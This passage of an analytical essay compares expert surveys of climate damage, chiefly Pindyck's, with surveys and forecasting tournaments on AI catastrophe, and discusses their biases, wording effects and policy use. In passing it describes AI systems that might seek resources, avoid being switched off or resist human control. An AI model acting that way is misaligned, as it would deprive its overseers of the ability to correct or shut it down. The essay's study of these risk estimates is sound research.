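A fourth curve, the Pareto, shows how unstable these fits can be. When Pindyck fitted it to his hypothetical expert's answers in a 2016 working paper, the tail was so fat that the curve had no finite mean. This was possible because he fits the curves to a logarithmic measure of loss, which has no upper limit. When he fitted a Pareto curve to the full survey, the tail was very thin, and the curve matched the answers so badly that he dropped it.

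### Which way the errors push

Pindyck discusses the survey's weaknesses at length and concludes that the direction of the overall bias is unclear. Several of the problems he lists would raise the survey's estimate of the social cost of carbon (SCC).

Non-response may have biased the results. People with strong views about climate change may have been more likely to answer, and strong views are not necessarily informed ones. Pindyck had promised confidentiality and kept no identifying information, so he could not compare respondents with non-respondents. The bias could be large. If 9% of the people he contacted put the chance of a 20% loss at 26%, and the other 91% would have given the pilot's average of 5.6%, the overall average would be about 7%. There is no evidence that the non-respondents held this view, and the pilot was tiny, but the survey cannot rule it out.

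Some respondents may also have given higher probabilities than they believed, to strengthen the case for climate policy. There is no way to identify these answers, because the questionnaire was anonymous and asked about 2066.

Honest mistakes can also make the average too high, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Someone whose considered view is 2% can err downwards by at most two percentage points but upwards by ten or twenty, so careless answers don't cancel out. This bias is worst for small probabilities, including the tail probabilities the survey was designed to measure.

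Misunderstanding the terms could bias estimates in either direction. A respondent who thought that "business as usual" meant no climate policy at all, rather than no additional policy, would overestimate future damage. One who considered only measured GDP, despite the instruction to include indirect harm, would underestimate the loss. Respondents who did include ecosystems and social unrest had to guess at the value of those losses, and their guesses could also be biased in one direction.

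Some of the scientists were unfamiliar with discount rates. Since Pindyck accepted no negative rates, random mistakes would tend to raise the average rate and lower the SCC, though only in the pooled estimates. Respondents may also have interpreted "near zero" differently, and many were used to thinking about cuts in the level of emissions rather than in their growth rate. He expects both problems to add noise without a clear direction.

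Pindyck did not follow up with respondents, so he had to use a fixed rule to correct misunderstandings. Some respondents gave higher probabilities for larger losses, which is impossible when the question asks for the probability of a loss of "at least" 2%, 5% and so on. If the figures added up to less than 100%, he assumed they were probabilities for separate ranges of loss and added them together. Otherwise he dropped the answers.

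### The standard set by interviews

Pindyck says his survey falls short of a true expert elicitation. He writes that ideally he would have interviewed experts the way Granger Morgan recommends in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, demonstrates the method by asking a colleague how long it takes to drive to the airport.

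Morgan first asks for the maximum driving time. The colleague says 45 minutes, but when Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the minimum and for probabilities in between. He leaves the best estimate until last because people who start from one number tend to stay too close to it, an effect known as anchoring.

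Pindyck asked for the most likely loss immediately before the probabilities. If respondents anchored on that figure, their ranges would be too narrow and their tail probabilities too low. But he had already asked in the introduction whether the loss would be "only a few percent, or more than 20 percent", and in the question itself he mentioned the Great Depression and Japan's collapse at the end of the Second World War. These vivid examples could make a large loss seem more likely. The order and wording of the questions may have biased the answers in opposite directions.

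Morgan also advises against combining experts' answers, especially as an input to a nonlinear model, where a change in an input can have a disproportionate effect on the result. Pindyck combines answers in this way to produce his pooled estimates. The confident group's SCC illustrates the risk, since it depends heavily on a gap of 0.1 percentage points between two averages. Pindyck's individual estimates avoid most of this problem and are consistent with Morgan's view that the purpose of elicitation is to show the range of expert judgement.

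Interviews have limits too. Morgan cites 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, in which people's ranges were usually too narrow. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, which brings together 16 elicitations on energy technologies, also calls overconfidence a persistent problem. More seriously for Pindyck, Morgan doubts that predictive expertise exists where outcomes depend mainly on how people and societies behave. The effect of climate change on world GDP in 2066 depends partly on that behavior.

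### After publication

Pindyck's article seems to have drawn no direct published reply, although other researchers have cited it. Economists have continued to produce model-based estimates. *Meta-emulation* (2025) uses 14,152 SCC estimates from 446 papers and argues that their central assumption about damage is too pessimistic compared with studies of climate impacts. If that is right, the estimates from Pindyck's respondents are even further from those studies' findings than the models' estimates are. The economists he surveyed put the most likely loss in 2066 at 8.6% of GDP on average, while Nordhaus's review of damage studies had estimated a loss of about 2% for 3°C of warming.

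Pindyck suggested that a future survey could skip his formula and ask experts for the SCC directly. In *Pricing Carbon*, Drupp, Nesje and Schmidt (2024) similarly asked experts what the global carbon price should be. They approached about 2,100 people who had published on carbon pricing, and 445 recommended a price, a much higher response rate than Pindyck's. The mean recommendation was $50 for 2020, $92 for 2030 and $224 for 2050, with medians of $40, $70 and $100.

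The 2020 figures are far below the $174 that Pindyck calculated for economists, but they are recommended prices, not estimates of harm. Respondents may have chosen a price that governments could plausibly adopt, or one that would start low and rise. They also didn't have to state a probability of catastrophe, so a reader cannot tell whether someone who recommended $40 thought a catastrophe was unlikely or didn't take it into account.

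## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

Researchers who study AI risk usually ask only for a probability. They ask about human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, which are more extreme events than the ones climate economists ask about. Nothing suggests that the organisers of the AI studies copied the climate surveys. The largest AI study cites a survey of climate scientists, but only to show that scientists often don't reply to surveys. Studies in the two fields still have similar designs and several of the same problems.

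### The AI Impacts questionnaires

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, first surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report on the 2023 round, for which they tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading venues in 2022. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

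AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the results for three questions about extinction. Each respondent received one of them, chosen at random.

| Probability of | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

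The full wording also includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so these figures cover more than extinction. AI Impacts cannot tell how much of the probability is for extinction alone.

The last row conflicts with the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, but the questions were assigned to them at random, so the wording is the most likely cause. A specific route to disaster may be easier to imagine than an unspecified one.

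Nearly all respondents also had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. The worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This category is broader than extinction, and the question assumed that such AI would exist, so the answers should, if anything, have been higher than those in the table. Having to assign probabilities to the other four outcomes probably lowered them.

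These opinions all date from autumn 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not yet published the results as of October 2025.

### A tournament and a debate

In a forecasting tournament, participants compete to predict events and can revise their answers as they learn more. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held one on threats to humanity. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons.

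Forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction they correctly predicted, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. This gives participants a reason to think hard, but it rewards knowledge of the consensus, which may be wrong.

Grace and colleagues reprint the median forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
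|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0% to 4.0% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median is eight times the superforecasters', but the interval around the experts' median is so wide that the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap very well, since specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave almost the same answer as AI specialists. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence".

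The institute then held a more concentrated debate in April and May 2023, with eight weeks of reading, calls and written argument between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's small shift owed little to the sceptics. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

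Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The participants also looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would narrow the gap between the groups. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close about 5% of that gap.

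The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, meaning extinction or a large fall in population or wellbeing, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the 170-fold disagreement about 2100 is therefore about when harm would come and how bad it would be, which a questionnaire asking for a single answer would not have shown.

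### Who counts as an expert

The climate surveys were difficult because few people understood both the physical changes and the economic response. AI surveys have a similar problem. People who train neural networks know how they behave now, but have no special knowledge of how governments would react to a dangerous network. Only 10.3% of AI Impacts' respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

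*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey on the causes of disagreement over P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with technical terms. Their answers fell into two clusters, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an agent that could resist control.

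The tool camp knew less of the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Field suggests that better explanations could change minds. But causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. The group comparisons are also unreliable because safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, about ten people, most of them from a fellowship Field had contacted.

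Field's survey also shows why it is hard to infer people's attitudes from their probability estimates. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. In another recent survey of AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, but someone who worries more about misinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

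*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the first AI Impacts question. Their answers are far from independent, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, very probably including articles about the surveys. Economists who all take their damages from DICE create the same false agreement on a smaller scale.

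### Who replies

AI Impacts did more than Pindyck to limit non-response bias. It paid respondents $50, sent several reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers and highly cited authors were underrepresented, but neither characteristic changed the median much.

The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject, and so had no strong reason to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods points out that their median was also 5%, so worried volunteers probably did not produce the overall median. This comparison provides little evidence about the highest answers, which affect the mean of 16.2% far more than they affect the median.

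*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on attendees of a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question that asked about "unimpeded" AI development. Their mean estimate was 50.5% before the event, and their median estimate afterwards was 70%. The wording accounts for some of the difference from AI Impacts' 16.2%, but much of it must come from who chose to attend.

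Selection also affects the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may reflect the small size of the field, since people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying it. But it means that the experts' higher estimates of the risk are partly why they became experts.

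### How wording moves small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public and found the largest wording effect in either field. Respondents who were asked for a percentage gave a median probability of extinction from AI of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

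The second version changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more. Either way, people lean towards whole numbers between 0 and 100 when they fill in a percentage box and towards tiny fractions when they see a list of rare events. Pindyck's point about one-sided error applies to the percentage format.

AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were misled in this way. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would presumably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought more about the subject also gave somewhat higher answers, although they must have encountered other small probabilities while doing so. These arguments are reasonable, but a direct test would be better. AI Impacts could give half its respondents the "1 in X" format, as it already does with other variations in wording.

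Survey results are sometimes misdescribed when they are reported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to reality. The average for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of that scenario, although it was a forecast of the panel's opinion in 2030. It corrected the report after a reader objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel.

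### Means, medians and the missing model

In the first AI Impacts question, the lower half of respondents gave at most 5% each, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%, and the upper half contributes at least 85% of it. Nordhaus's catastrophe question produced the same pattern with 18 respondents, and it persists in the AI Impacts sample, which is 70 times larger.

The tournament's forecasts are even more dispersed. Excluding a few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of forecasts by superforecasters and experts range from about one in a million to 37%. The top 5% alone would add at least 1.85 percentage points to the mean, almost five times the superforecasters' median. A government that gave every forecaster an equal chance of being right would have to use the mean rather than the median, which hides this spread.

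The two fields differ most in the evidence available to respondents. Climate experts judging losses of 20% or 25% of output had physical models and more than a century of temperature records. This evidence limits what a well-informed person can believe about 3°C of warming, though it doesn't settle the economic damage or the chance of extreme warming. Nothing comparable limits beliefs about whether an advanced AI system would try to take control or succeed. Grace and colleagues list what forecasters use instead, including trends in computing, comparisons with other technologies, and theories of how goal-directed agents behave.

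This may explain why the disagreement is so much wider in the AI tournament. Pindyck's climate scientists expected 1.4 times the loss his economists did, while the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters gave estimates that differed by a factor of eight. Pindyck also asked about five thresholds, which let him draw a rough probability curve and catch contradictory answers. Neither is possible with a single question about extinction.

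### Choosing experts by track record

When experts disagree this much, one remedy is to give more weight to those who have been right before. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a formal way to do this. Each expert gives a range for the answer to each of a set of test questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If the ranges are meant to contain the truth 90% of the time, about 18 out of 20 should. Experts get more weight if their ranges are accurate by this measure and narrow enough to be informative, and those who do badly can get none.

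In 2021 a team led by Kevin Rennert at the think tank Resources for the Future used this method in estimating the social cost of carbon. They interviewed ten specialists in long-run economic growth, tested them on questions with known answers, and combined their forecasts of growth up to 2300. This meets Morgan's standard better than a questionnaire does, but scoring well on known growth rates is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting three centuries ahead.

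Tournaments apply the same principle by recruiting superforecasters instead of weighting answers afterwards. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the record gives no strong reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

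It would be hard for any forecasting record to show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. If no catastrophe happens, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 99.6% chance and the second 97%, so both will look right. Telling them apart would take about a hundred independent risks of the same size. If each had a true probability of 3%, there would be a 5% chance that none of them happened, compared with 68% if each had a probability of 0.38%. Good forecasts of elections or benchmark scores show general skill, but they don't show which of these two estimates is more accurate.

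### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts about the speed of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and many have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that tournament participants underestimated progress on three language-model benchmarks, and that the superforecasters underestimated it most.

Forecasts of when AI will reach milestones in mathematics can differ widely. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, as listed in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam contest for undergraduates in 2051 and to prove publishable theorems in 2066. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2023 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 22 years and to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years,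 or about 2050. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answering *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median of December 2035, about 15 years earlier than the survey. Both questions require the AI to work without human help. Grace and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2024, which makes the 2051 forecast for the Putnam look late.

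Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research were mostly right. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. It is tempting to conclude that the worried forecasters are right about catastrophe as well, but the probability has two parts:

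chance of catastrophe = chance of advanced AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

An error about the speed of AI progress mainly affects the first part. When superforecasters in the tournament had to assume human-level or similarly transformative AI by 2070, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. This suggests that correcting their view of AI progress would raise their forecast several times over but still leave it at a third of the experts' 3%.

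The second part depends on what goals AI systems have, whether people can control them and how societies respond. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it may also alarm governments sooner, as some of the worried debaters thought GPT-4 had done. AI Impacts' respondents also separated speed from danger. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

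### Whether a government should use the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They say there are no similar past events to count and no adequate theory from which to derive a probability. That leaves subjective judgement, and nobody can show that a forecaster is good at judging events this rare. They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could accept, and that somebody's guess does not provide one.

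AI Impacts replies that policy rests on guesses anyway. A government that lets a technology develop freely is also guessing the size of the risk, without stating its guess. Pindyck made much the same argument for using surveys rather than models.

No policy avoids the question, as the reply says, but that doesn't mean the government should take 5% from a survey and calculate with it. A decision usually requires only a judgment that the probability is above or below some threshold, and people who disagree about the number may still agree on that. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts gave very different probabilities of extinction, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when a policy is costly and the threshold falls between the competing estimates.

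### From a probability to a sum of money

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much spending such probabilities could justify. He starts from the value that American regulators place on preventing one death, roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

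Weitzman took the same step from a 10°C world to years of income, and the result here is just as sensitive to the probability. The superforecasters' 0.38% would justify spending $38,000 per person, and the AI experts' 3% would justify $300,000. AI Impacts' mean of 16.2% would justify $1.6 million, nearly 19 years' income, which shows that the simple multiplication fails for large risks. The survey figures also don't fit the method exactly, because Jones considers risks over the next decade or two, whereas the tournament's forecasts run to 2100, when most people now alive will have died of other causes.

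The calculation also assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Jones's fuller model allows spending to be only partly effective, and he still finds that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified without counting future generations. The effectiveness of the spending matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. Suppose each American made a single payment of 1% of a year's income, about $860. If that removed the entire risk, it would be worthwhile at any probability above about 1 in 12,000, and every tournament group's forecast would justify it. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 0.86%, and the experts' forecast would justify the payment but the superforecasters' would not.

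Pindyck needed to know how far emissions growth would have to fall to make a catastrophe very unlikely, so he asked his respondents. AI Impacts asked whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and 70% said yes, but it did not ask how much doing so would lower the risk.
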